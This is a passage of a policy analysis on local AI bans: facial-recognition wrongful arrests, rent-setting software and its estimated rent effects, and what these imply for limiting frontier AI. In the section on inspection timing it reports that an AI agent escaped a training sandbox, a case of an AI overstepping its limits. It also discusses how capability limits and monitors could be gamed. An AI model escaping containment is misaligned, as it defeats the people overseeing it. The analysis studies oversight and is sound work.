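Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail for bank fraud in Maryland, where she had never been. Her case took about five years to become public. A bank investigator had emailed the suspect's picture to a national list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a search and replied with Williams's name. A ban that covered only searches by the police would not have prevented this.

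Yu and Wessler say that at least seven of the arrests followed a photo line-up that the software had tainted. The software picks out people who look like the suspect, so if police show a witness one of them among filler photographs, the lookalike stands out and the witness's choice seems to confirm the match. The witness's mistake is therefore not independent of the software's. Officers have also ignored obvious differences between the suspect and the person they arrested. In New York, police arrested Trevis Williams, who is 6 feet 2 inches tall, when they were looking for a man who was 5 feet 6.

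A rule against relying on such evidence might prevent many of these arrests without a ban. Under a settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit police may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo line-up, and Indiana has passed a similar law. In Osorio's case, a federal judge in Kentucky ruled in November 2026 that the Constitution forbids arrests based on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Internal policies have done less. Osorio's complaint says the Florence police already treated matches only as leads, but that the detective failed to verify this one.

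### Unsolved crimes and harms without an arrest

Individual cases are the strongest evidence for the police's position. Miami's 50 convictions probably include some offenders whom officers would not otherwise have found. San Francisco has about twice Miami's population, so similar use there would lead to about 75 arrests and 20 convictions a year, or about two arrests at New Orleans's rate. Without the ban, the number of arrests would probably fall between these figures, and police would have caught some of the suspects anyway. New Orleans police had already identified two of their suspects before the search results came back.

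A ban on facial recognition could also increase crime by weakening deterrence. Doleac (2024) reviews research on crime policy and concludes that raising the chance of being caught deters crime more than longer or harsher punishment does. But offenders have to know that the chance has risen. As Taliaferro points out, Boston officials said the police had never used facial recognition, although they had, so it could have deterred few people there.

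Opponents of the technology say that counting wrongful arrests misses much of the harm. A count gives Robert Dillon's night in a Florida jail the same weight as Kimberlee Williams's six months, and it leaves out the people whom New Orleans police investigated because of false matches but never arrested. Dillon pledged the title to his truck to pay for his release and lost income during months of prosecution, and his mugshot is still online.

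Tracking may harm people whom police never investigate. New Orleans's live cameras scan everyone who walks past, and Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU called that system "the stuff of authoritarian surveillance states". People may avoid a protest, a clinic or a place of worship if they think police can identify everyone there. Taliaferro cites research by Beraja and colleagues that found facial recognition can reduce political unrest, a category that includes ordinary protests.

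Crime statistics don't measure how many people stayed home from protests, and no study has compared protest attendance in cities with and without bans. Better evidence on arrests would therefore not settle the argument for people who mainly object to tracking.

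## Effects on rents

Aaron Peskin, the supervisor who wrote San Francisco's ban on rent-setting software, said it would "bring down rents in San Francisco", according to PYMNTS. No study appears to have compared rents before and after any such ban. Economists have instead estimated how much the software raised rents while landlords were free to use it, which gives a rough idea of how much a ban could lower them.

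### What the software did

RealPage recommended rents to landlords, discouraged them from bargaining with tenants, and sometimes advised them to accept more empty flats in exchange for higher rents, according to the investigative news site ProPublica.

Rent-setting software can raise rents by helping each landlord notice sooner that demand is rising, or by setting rents for competing landlords as if one company owned all their buildings. Rent laws mainly target the second effect, which economists call coordination. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tried to separate the two effects. They used conference surveys, press releases and company announcements to work out when each property manager adopted the software, then matched those dates to rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019 their data covered about 37,000 buildings,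 and managers who used the software ran 34% of the flats.

The first comparison was between buildings that used the software and similarly priced buildings in the same area that did not. In 2009, the worst year of the recession, users charged 3.8% less than non-users. In 2015, during the recovery, they charged 2.7% more and had slightly more empty flats. Software that only pushed rents up could not have produced the 2009 result, so it must have helped landlords react faster to the market, but either effect could explain the 2015 result.

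They also found that where more of the nearby flats used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had more empty flats. For YieldStar, an increase of ten percentage points in the local share was associated with rents about 0.4% higher and occupancy about 0.4 percentage points lower. Strong local demand does not explain this pattern, because it would have filled flats, but higher running costs in those neighbourhoods might.

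The main test addresses that problem. If one of two landlords with similar buildings raises its rent, some of its tenants move to the other. A landlord maximising only its own profit limits the increase to avoid losing those tenants. A program maximising the two landlords' joint profit recommends a higher rent, because tenants who move still pay rent to one of the two.

Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how readily tenants in ten cities switched homes, then calculated the profit margin that each theory of pricing would produce. They subtracted each margin from the actual rent to get the running cost that the theory implies. A building's running cost should not depend on how many similar buildings are nearby, so the theory whose implied costs are less related to local competition is the better one.

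From 2009 to 2017, the test favoured joint profit maximisation among YieldStar's users and, separately, among users of Lease Rent Options (LRO), the main rival program until RealPage bought it in December 2017. There was no significant evidence of coordination between users of the two programs. For 2018 and 2019, when RealPage owned both, the evidence for full coordination among all users was not significant, perhaps because the company still ran the programs separately.

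In 2019, joint pricing within each program added an average of $24.90 a month, or 1.4%, to a rent of $1,798. If the merged company had coordinated pricing across all its users, the increase would have been $53.10. Calder-Wang and Kim apply the lower figure to about 4.2 million flats nationwide and give an annual total of "about $1.5 billion". But $25 a month on 4.2 million flats is $1.26 billion a year, which matches their own monthly total of $105 million.

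Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate leaves out any rent increases by landlords who did not use the software but could charge more because their competitors did. But they could not inspect the programs, so their test shows only that rents looked coordinated.

### Why the estimates range from 1.5% to 4%

*The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*, published by the White House Council of Economic Advisers in December 2024, gave a much higher figure. It estimated that coordination cost tenants in affected buildings $70 a month, or 4% of rent, and $3.8 billion in total in 2023. The monthly amount varied from $34 in the Los Angeles area to more than $100 in six other metropolitan areas.

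The White House economists assumed that landlords coordinated, while Calder-Wang and Kim tested for it. This does not explain the gap between the $70 and $25 estimates, because $25 is also Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of what full coordination within each program would add to rents. Higher rents do not explain it either, since $70 is 4% of about $1,750, which is close to the average rent in Calder-Wang and Kim's study.

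The likelier explanation is how readily tenants are assumed to leave. Under a standard formula, a landlord's most profitable margin, as a share of the rent, is one divided by the percentage of tenants it would lose by raising the rent 1%. Calder-Wang and Kim put that percentage at 3.26 for an average building. Take a flat that costs $1,230 a month to run:

| Tenants lost if the rent rises 1% | Most profitable rent | Increase |
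|---|---|---|
| 3.26% (separate pricing) | $1,774 | – |
| 3.16% | $1,799 | $25 |
| 3.00% | $1,845 | $71 |

In this example, coordination adds $25 if it lowers the percentage from 3.26 to 3.16, and about $70 if it lowers it to 3.00. Small errors in measuring tenants' behaviour therefore greatly change the estimate. The White House economists had only metropolitan averages for rents and software use, and described their results as a guide to the size of the cost. Majidzadeh, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Alleged ‘Algorithmic Collusion’ In Rental Housing*, say the White House took its figures on tenants' behaviour from Calder-Wang and Kim. Those figures must have come from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper. The building-level estimate of $25 is better supported than the $70 estimate, although it covers only ten cities.

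In *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case* (2026), Doane, Froeb and colleagues argue that the effect is only about 1.5%, but they take that figure from the same study by Calder-Wang and Kim. They say the effect is small because apartment buildings are nearly full. American buildings were 94.3% full in February 2026, so if one landlord raises its rent, its competitors have little room for the tenants who want to leave. Competitors therefore do little to hold down that landlord's rent, and landlords gain little by coordinating with them. Two of the paper's four authors have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

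Their explanation is plausible, but it comes from a computer model of landlords' behaviour. Calder-Wang and Kim's estimates suggest another reason for the small effect. About 79% of tenants who left a building in their data moved to rented homes that the data didn't cover, such as houses and small blocks, so tenants would still have other places to rent even if every large landlord used the same program.

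Other figures are harder to interpret. In *Make The Most Of Your Inventory with AI Revenue Management*, RealPage advertises that its software helps landlords "outperform the market by 2-4%", but some of that gain could come from filling flats faster. Majidzadeh and colleagues compared about 5,000 buildings managed by RealPage clients to similar buildings and found that the clients charged $0.23 more per square foot. That is $184 a month for an 800-square-foot flat, more than seven times Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate. However, they did not match buildings on amenities, and buildings that use the software are more likely to have pools and clubhouses.

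*Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (Ranade, 2026) compared neighbourhoods by the share of homes owned by five large landlords named in the federal RealPage complaint. Rent growth from 2019 to 2023 was 2.8 percentage points higher where that share was twice as large, and the link was stronger in neighbourhoods where most residents were not white. The study measured ownership rather than use of RealPage's software, and the overall result was only marginally significant, so it is weak evidence of what a ban would do.

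### Which part of the effect a ban removes

Bans like San Francisco's, which target nonpublic competitor data, would lower rents by the full $25 only if those data were the source of the coordination. The LRO results cast some doubt on whether they were. The Justice Department said in its complaint against RealPage that LRO needed less private data from competitors than YieldStar did. Yet Calder-Wang and Kim's test also favoured joint pricing among LRO's users, and the link between higher rents and the local share of users was, if anything, stronger for LRO.

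Private data may therefore be only part of the problem. Calder-Wang and Kim suggest that a program could arrive at high rents by mistake. If it learned from periods when competitors raised rents at the same time, its data would show few tenants leaving after an increase, and it would underestimate how likely tenants are to leave over higher rent. It could make that mistake using only a landlord's own records, which even New York State's broad law allows.

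A law that made landlords give up the software entirely would also slow their response to the market. If the local market was rising, as in 2015, this would probably lower rents further. If it was falling, as in 2009, the law could raise rents, because landlords without the software were slow to cut them that year.

### A fall too small to see

RealPage's programs set rents for about 10.4% of rented homes in American metropolitan areas. If each of those homes carried a $25 monthly mark-up and a ban removed it completely, the average rent would fall by $2.60 a month, or 0.14% of an $1,800 rent. A tenant in an affected building would save $300 a year, but the change in the city's average would probably be too small to notice.

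The average rent would fall more in a city where more landlords used the software. The Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco seeks ban of software* (2024) reports that the city's ordinance put the share of landlords using such programs at as much as 70%, though RealPage said it was smaller. The table shows the fall in the average rent for three levels of use, with the fall as a share of $1,800 in brackets.

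| Share of homes using the software | If the mark-up is $25 | If the mark-up is $70 |
|---|---|---|
| 10.4%, the national figure | $2.60 (0.14%) | $7.28 (0.40%) |
| 34%, as in Calder-Wang and Kim's buildings | $8.50 (0.47%) | $23.80 (1.3%) |
| 70%, the ordinance's claim | $17.50 (0.97%) | $49.00 (2.7%) |

These figures leave out tenants in buildings whose landlords didn't use the software. If those landlords had also been charging $2 more because of it, the national fall in rent would be about $4.40 instead of $2.60.

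The $2.60 monthly saving is far smaller than the change in city rents in an ordinary year. RealPage's research division reported that rents rose by 13.4% in the San Francisco area, 7.3% in Seattle and 6.6% in New York in the year to the third quarter of 2011. On an $1,800 rent, San Francisco's rise would be about $240 a month, more than 90 times the saving.

As with robbery, comparing a city with similar ones removes only some of this variation. If rent growth still typically differs by three percentage points a year, the noise in the average for 15 cities with bans is about 0.8 points. Researchers would then have a good chance of detecting an effect only if it were about 2.2% or larger. Only the largest figure in the table is that large. Detecting the 0.14% fall would require about 3,600 cities with bans.

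Rent control is easier to study because it limits rents directly. *Effectiveness of Rent Controls* (2026) compared Spanish municipalities with and without a rent control policy and found that it lowered annual rent growth by about three percentage points, from 7.2% before the policy. That is more than 20 times the effect of a software ban estimated from the national figures, yet it was statistically significant only after the study accounted for other differences between the municipalities.

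### Did the bans raise rents?

The Washington Examiner's *The tech ban driving up housing prices* (June 2026) blamed bans on algorithmic rent-setting for rising rents. Over the previous year, rents had risen by 7.3% in New York City and 16.9% in San Francisco, both of which had banned the practice.

The timing of the bans does not fit well with an effect on rents. New York State's ban took effect on 15 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law* (2025), so landlords could still use the software for about half of the year in question. San Francisco's ban began eight months before the city's year of rapid rent growth. A ban that took the software away from landlords should have had most of its effect in the first year, unless they were slow to comply. Tenants suing Greystar in San Francisco allege that it did not comply.

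The size of the increase is an even bigger problem for the claim. Calder-Wang and Kim found that the software's largest effect in any year was the 3.8% cut in 2009. If 70% of San Francisco's landlords used the software and each charged 3.8% more after losing it, the average rent would rise by 2.7%, less than a sixth of 16.9%. But that cut came during a recession. When rents are rising, landlords with the software charge more than others, so taking it away should slow the rise.

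New York is also a weak example because a ban there could not have changed many rents. Calder-Wang and Kim left the city out of their main test because many of its flats are rent-stabilised and few landlords had adopted the software. Market rents on new leases in Manhattan had risen by 36% over a recent four-year period, according to *Why Pricing Rules for Affordable Rental Housing Backfire*, a Fix Homelessness article opposing the ban. That is about 8% a year, and most of the period came before the ban.

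Rents in San Francisco also rose this fast in 2011. The market was tightening before the ban began. CRE Daily's *San Francisco Bans ‘Price-Fixing’ Software for Apartments* reported in 2024 that vacancy was at its lowest since early 2020. A fair test of how bans affect rents would also include Philadelphia, Minneapolis, San Diego and Seattle, which had bans by June 2026.

A more serious argument is that bans could raise rents, at least slightly. Doane and colleagues point out that a landlord who can see that a competitor has many empty flats knows the competitor will soon cut its rent, and may cut first. Without that information, the landlord sets one rent for average conditions. In their model, sharing occupancy data increases competition and lowers rents, so a law against sharing it would raise them.

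Better forecasts have a similar effect in the model. A landlord who is unsure about next month's demand may keep a flat empty in the hope of finding a tenant who will pay more, and a good forecast reduces the reason to wait. Fix Homelessness makes a simpler version of this argument, warning that landlords without the software will overprice their flats and leave them empty for longer.

Calder-Wang and Kim found higher rents and emptier buildings in neighbourhoods where more landlords used the same program. If sharing data made landlords compete harder, those neighbourhoods should have had lower rents and fuller buildings. This finding does not disprove the model, because running costs may explain part of the pattern and the data stop in 2019. But no similar test against actual rents has yet supported the model.

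### The missing study

RealPage's purchase of LRO in December 2017 is the closest thing to a before-and-after test. If having one owner for both programs made coordination easier, rents should have risen most in areas where many landlords used them. Majidzadeh and colleagues found no consistent, significant effect, and neither did Calder-Wang and Kim in a similar test. But RealPage kept the programs' databases separate, so the purchase may have changed very little, which makes these results weak evidence against coordination.

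Bans offer a better test because they began at different times, so economists could compare each city with others that had no ban yet. The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, proposed in November 2025, largely ended that opportunity because it restricts the company's use of competitors' private data nationwide, including in cities without a ban. If rents in San Francisco and Denver now move together, San Francisco's ban may have had no effect, or the settlement may have brought much the same change to Denver.

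San Diego's ban had been in effect for only five months before the settlement, and Seattle's for four. The bans in New York State and Berkeley came after it, with Berkeley's taking effect in January 2026, according to Morgan Lewis. Most leases last a year or more, so many tenants in San Diego and Seattle had not yet renewed when the settlement made the comparison less clear. Some landlords and software companies had already changed their practices because of the lawsuits.

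A useful study would have to compare buildings instead of cities, because a $25 mark-up is 1.4% of the rent in a building that uses the software, ten times its effect on the national average rent. Researchers would need each building's monthly rents and occupancy, the program it used, and the date the program stopped using private data. They could then check whether the rent gap between buildings with and without the software narrowed after a ban. Calder-Wang and Kim's yearly estimates for the recovery had a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, so data on their scale would be just enough to detect a 1.4% change, and a handful of cities would provide less.

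The settlement could also provide a test of whether private data kept rents up. In 2019, managers that used the software ran 43% of the buildings in Calder-Wang and Kim's Seattle data and 3% in their Milwaukee data. If so, removing the data everywhere should slow rent growth more in Seattle than in Milwaukee. But the expected difference is only about 0.6%, and Seattle's own ban began four months before the settlement.

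RealPage could provide the most direct evidence by running the old and new versions of its software on the same buildings in the same week and comparing the recommended rents. Landlords reportedly accepted 80% to 90% of its recommendations, so the difference would be a fair guide to the effect on rents, though it would leave out how competitors respond. Calder-Wang and Kim suggest that antitrust authorities could subpoena the algorithms. State attorneys general who are still suing RealPage could ask for the comparison as evidence.

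## What the record implies for prohibiting frontier capabilities

The local bans restrict who may use an AI tool, sell it or act on its results, but none of them tries to stop a company from developing one. Since 2025, campaigners, members of Congress and OpenAI have proposed going further by limiting how capable the most advanced AI models may become or by letting a regulator block dangerous ones.

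### The proposals

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and strong public support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI "vastly more capable than humans". The statement had more than 50,000 signatures when the AI Safety Newsletter reprinted it. Early signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the broadcaster Steve Bannon (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The statement does not specify how to recognise superintelligence or who would enforce the prohibition.

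Members of Congress had put forward three more detailed proposals by early December 2026. All three would set up a Commerce Department regulator to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

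In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that AI companies should accept limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show adequate safeguards. The suggested measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed this measure eight days earlier in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

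Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the rival company Anthropic, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's scores and offered to work on shared measures. But he also warned that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards other training methods.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | What would lift the restriction | Who would check |
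|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Not stated |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Models the government finds dangerous | A decision on each model | Commerce Department regulator |
| MONITOR Act | Releasing an advanced model without approval | Approval of each model | Commerce Department regulator |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Dangerous models and, if the government chooses, the pace of progress | Government decision | Evaluators inside the companies |
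| OpenAI's common limits | Training models past an agreed score | Better ways to understand and monitor AI | Not stated |

### Two readings of the local bans

The police bans were in some ways easy cases, because a city was only restricting its own staff's use of a tool that few other people wanted. Yet officers in San Francisco and Austin had other agencies run searches for them, and New Orleans and Virginia reversed their bans within two years. A limit on frontier AI would hold back the main product of very rich companies, a product that many customers want and governments may want too. If bans are evaded and reversed when so little is at stake, a limit on frontier AI should fare worse.

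Supporters of a prohibition can answer that people got around the bans because they were local. Austin's officers emailed a suburb that had no ban, and Italians could still use ChatGPT by appearing to be in another country. A national law would cover the suburb too. It would also apply to a few developers instead of every employer or landlord in a city, and governments have gotten quick results by putting pressure on a single supplier. OpenAI changed ChatGPT within four weeks of Italy's order, and RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' current private data anywhere in the country.

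The fact that these laws were local explains the borrowed searches well, but it doesn't explain why San Francisco's rent law lets software companies switch to public listings, or why so few employers in New York City published a bias audit. Those gaps come from the wording of the laws and from how little outsiders could see. A federal law with similar wording and no inspectors would have the same gaps.

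No local government tried to stop a company from building an AI system, so neither side can cite one that succeeded. The record is better evidence of how people get around a rule than of whether a government could halt a line of research.

### Defining a capability nobody has built

A city official can read a program's manual to find out whether it matches faces. A developer finds out what a frontier model can do by testing it after training, and may miss abilities that nobody thought to test for. A law that banned a specific capability would therefore leave a developer unsure whether its next model was legal until the model was built.

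Legislators could instead limit something they can measure beforehand, such as the computing power used in training. But developers keep getting more from the same computing power, so a fixed limit would gradually restrict less. For this reason, a commenter quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is a better measure than computing power.

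Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), which it learns to do during pretraining on an enormous body of text. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of 50% in text it has never seen has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options every time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid going below a certain number. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss, which is 0.69 for a perplexity of 2.

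Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 but does not know what they will be, according to a passage quoted in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Under the proposal, developers would stop at an agreed point until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. They can measure log-perplexity during training, so they would know when they were close.

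Scores are hard to compare across companies because, as Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models predict a thousand-word article equally well, each with a total log error of 900, the one that splits it into 1,300 tokens scores 0.69 per token, and the one that splits it into 1,800 scores 0.50. A ban on scores below 0.6 would stop the second company but not the first. A regulator could probably solve this problem by dividing by words instead of tokens.

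Deliberate gaming is harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model trained never to produce the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, and it would satisfy any limit while remaining extremely capable. Auditors would catch a trick this crude by reading the training code and data, or by briefly retraining the model to bring out hidden abilities. But the paper also describes changes that would be hard to classify, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, which a company might do to evade the limit or because it works better.

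A developer could also comply honestly and still make large gains. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

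In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. He used 19 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He estimated how their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, depended on perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. A limit on perplexity would therefore have cut the rate of progress by about half at most. Ivanov is not sure the result applies to the leading companies' private models, especially if a limit gave them a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

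San Francisco's rent law left a similar gap by allowing public data. The comparison is a valid warning that companies will move to whatever a law leaves open, but it does not show that the law is pointless. Larsen and colleagues still support the limit. They suggest the companies could amend the standard as they find gaps in it, and Pachocki's proposal already allows for "other measurements" besides perplexity.

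The three congressional proposals mostly avoid the problem by leaving the judgement to a regulator. A regulator can respond to a redesigned model without waiting for a new law, but it can also narrow the law, as New York City's consumer agency did in its rule on hiring tools. The results would depend heavily on who ran the new office and what the statute required it to block.

### What outsiders can see

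Most of the local bans covered acts that were very hard to detect, such as an email to another police force or a calculation on a landlord's computer. Training a leading model is harder to hide. It takes large amounts of computing power and energy, so regulators can monitor those resources to see which companies are scaling up, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). The size of a pretraining run also roughly predicts how capable the model will be.

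That gives a national regulator an advantage no city had, but it applies mainly to pretraining. From outside, a data center looks much the same whether its chips are answering customers' questions or running reinforcement learning on a pretrained model. If a limit on perplexity moved work from pretraining to reinforcement learning, it would also make that work harder for outsiders to monitor.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". The company proposes to publish how much of its research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its own risk staff's.

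The local record gives reasons to doubt figures that companies choose to publish. San Francisco's police reported their forbidden searches years late, and some employers in New York City paid for bias audits that they never published. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors' results could also be withheld or reported late unless the law requires them to go straight to the government.

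Having few developers helps most with inspection. New York City's agency could not have placed an inspector with every employer that uses hiring software, but a federal regulator could place several with each leading AI company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes. Representative Scott Franklin, who helped introduce the original FRONTIER Act in July 2026, said it covered only a "handful" of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The record of local bans shows that waiting for complaints worked badly, but it does not show how well resident inspectors would work, because no local ban used them.

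The timing of an inspection matters too. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Requiring approval before release would not have prevented the escape, which happened during development. Evaluators inside the company might have noticed the danger earlier, though no public evidence shows that they would have.

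### Who would act on a breach

Tenants sue under the rent laws because they have money at stake. When a developer trains a forbidden model, nobody has quite the same reason to sue, because the harm may come later or not at all. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, which would give victims a reason to sue. But a lawsuit after a disaster is a poor substitute for preventing it, especially if the company couldn't pay for all the damage.

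Competitors may have a stronger motive to complain. A company that stopped at an agreed limit would lose customers to one that secretly went past it, and its engineers would be well qualified to recognise the signs. This is plausible but untested, since none of the local cases began with a competitor's complaint. OpenAI's proposal also gives a competitor nowhere to complain. Constantin notes that it does not name a first limit, say who would check compliance, or set any consequence for a breach. Larsen and colleagues want a third party to judge disputes.

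If a developer expected to earn $5 billion from a forbidden model and saw a one in ten chance of being fined, only a fine above $50 billion would deter it. The power to block the model is a much stronger deterrent because it takes away the earnings, as Italy's order did to OpenAI within Italy.

A government with the power to prohibit frontier capabilities may not want to use it. Altman and Brockman write that countries have a growing security interest in having the most capable systems. A national regulator might therefore be asked to block a model that the same government's armed forces want. City councils faced a small version of this conflict when their own police broke local bans.

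### Rivals abroad and open weights

A police officer could get round a ban by sending an email. Getting round a national ban on training would be far harder, because a company would have to move its researchers and a great deal of computing equipment to another country. But its customers could switch more easily. If American companies stopped at a limit and developers elsewhere did not, people could switch to a foreign model, as Italians might have switched to another chatbot in 2023 had more been available.

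How soon that would matter depends on the size of the lead. Suppose the leaders are 10 points ahead on the Epoch index and other developers keep improving at 13.3 points a year, the rate Ivanov found for open-weight models. Rivals would catch up in about nine months if the limit stopped the leaders completely, and in about 19 months if it only slowed them to 6.9 points a year. Catching up may take longer than this, because rivals who learn by copying the leaders' models would slow down too.

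An order like Italy's would not work on an open-weight model, because no regulator can recall the copies people have downloaded. A rule on open weights therefore has to apply before release and reach the developer. The MONITOR Act would apply before American companies release their models, but it could not reach a company in China.

Altman and Brockman use the risk of falling behind as an argument for shared rules. OpenAI says its September pause came at "a real competitive cost", and companies will be reluctant to accept such a disadvantage alone. An international agreement would remove much of the reason to cheat or move. We cannot tell from the local bans whether such an agreement is achievable, because cities do not compete with one another for military power, and a city that bans facial recognition loses little if its neighbour keeps using it. The supporters' claim that an international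 rule would be harder to get around than a local one is reasonable, but it rests on reasoning about incentives, and so far no example in this record supports it.

### Courts, Congress and unused progress

Unlike the local laws, a federal statute could not be overridden by a higher level of government, but it would still be subject to the First Amendment. The judge who blocked part of New York State's rent law treated software's recommendations as commercial speech. Since a language model's output is all words, a developer could argue that blocking a model's release restricts the developer's speech. The New York ruling is a weak guide to how a court would decide, because it was a close decision at an early stage and the government's interest in preventing a catastrophe would be stronger than its interest in lower rents. A limit on training looks safer, because it restricts what a company does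 with its computers before the public receives any output from the model.

Voluntary limits carry a different legal risk. Antitrust law, which the renters used against RealPage, also generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output. Kaplan says that under OpenAI's proposal each company would adopt the limits individually, which may reduce the risk. A statute would reduce it further, because companies obeying a law have not made an agreement with one another.

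Passing a statute is harder than passing an ordinance. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) attributed the lack of agreement partly to President Trump's opposition to regulation. Positions have changed quickly, though. A Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would have overridden state AI laws, but by December none of the three main proposals would have overridden stronger state laws.

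Companies will also try to shape the text of any prohibition. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that a leaked discussion draft of a bill from Anthropic is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. This is one critic's view, but sellers and police won exceptions to many of the local laws, which gives some reason to watch such drafts closely.

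Legislators who want to limit frontier models would probably find a limit easier to pass before the models exist. Tempe's council was taking plate readers from police who had used them, but a limit on future models would take nothing from people who rely on current ones.

One of the firmer lessons of the local record is that a frontier limit would be harder to keep than to pass. Its supporters would have the same trouble as supporters of New Orleans's ban in showing what it had prevented, while patients and businesses could name the medicines and products they were waiting for.

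Repealing a limit on frontier capabilities could also do more damage than repeal did in New Orleans, where police made few official requests afterwards. Larsen and colleagues warn that developers would go on improving their methods while a limit kept them from using the improvements, so progress could jump if someone stole those methods or the limit ended suddenly. They would also restrict research into better training methods, but they think even a temporary limit is probably worthwhile for the extra time it provides. That depends on how people use the time and how fast the jump would be, and local bans offer no evidence on either.

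### Flat bans and conditional rules

One argument for a flat ban is that it is easier to police than a conditional one. Under a flat ban, an inspector only has to establish that the forbidden thing happened. Under a conditional ban, the inspector must also decide whether the user met the condition, which the user usually knows more about.

New York City's hiring law supports the argument, since city staff missed most of the possible violations that state auditors found at the same companies. San Francisco's ban on facial recognition was simpler to apply, and the police admitted breaking it once the requests came to light.

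But the requests took years to come to light. A flat ban made violations easy to judge but no easier to find. New Orleans learned more about its official searches after it replaced its ban with a conditional rule, because police had to report each request, though they left out the live alerts. How much a council learned depended mainly on reporting duties and on whether anybody checked the reports.

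The flat bans mostly applied to police, while the hiring law applied to private employers, so the difference in results may come from who had to obey. Even San Francisco's flat ban became harder to judge once departments could keep products with built-in facial recognition. The record supports the claim that flat rules are easier to judge, but it cannot establish that people obey them more.

A ban on frontier AI has this advantage only if an inspector can recognise what is banned. "Superintelligence" does not meet that standard yet, because experts could disagree for months about whether a particular model qualified. No company could meet the Statement's conditions alone, so it would work as a flat ban for any one developer, but it would be clear only until somebody built a borderline case. A numerical limit on perplexity is much easier to apply, provided that auditors can catch developers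 gaming it, but Ivanov estimates that it would leave about half of progress unrestricted.

Approving models one at a time, as under the MONITOR Act, would cover a model however the company had trained it. But it would be difficult to decide what counts as safe. Larsen and colleagues think companies could game a requirement to write a convincing safety case more easily than a limit on a concrete measure. The regulator would also decide on each model after the company had spent heavily to finish it and customers were waiting for it. San Diego's council, which had to review its plate readers regularly, voted several times to keep them before it ended the programme.

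OpenAI's proposal combines the two kinds of rule, with a fixed line that moves once developers meet a condition. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The criticism is fair as long as the proposal doesn't put a number on the first line or say who decides whether developers have met the condition. If a statute supplied both, the line would be about as firm as most of the bans in this record, which councils could also amend by a vote.

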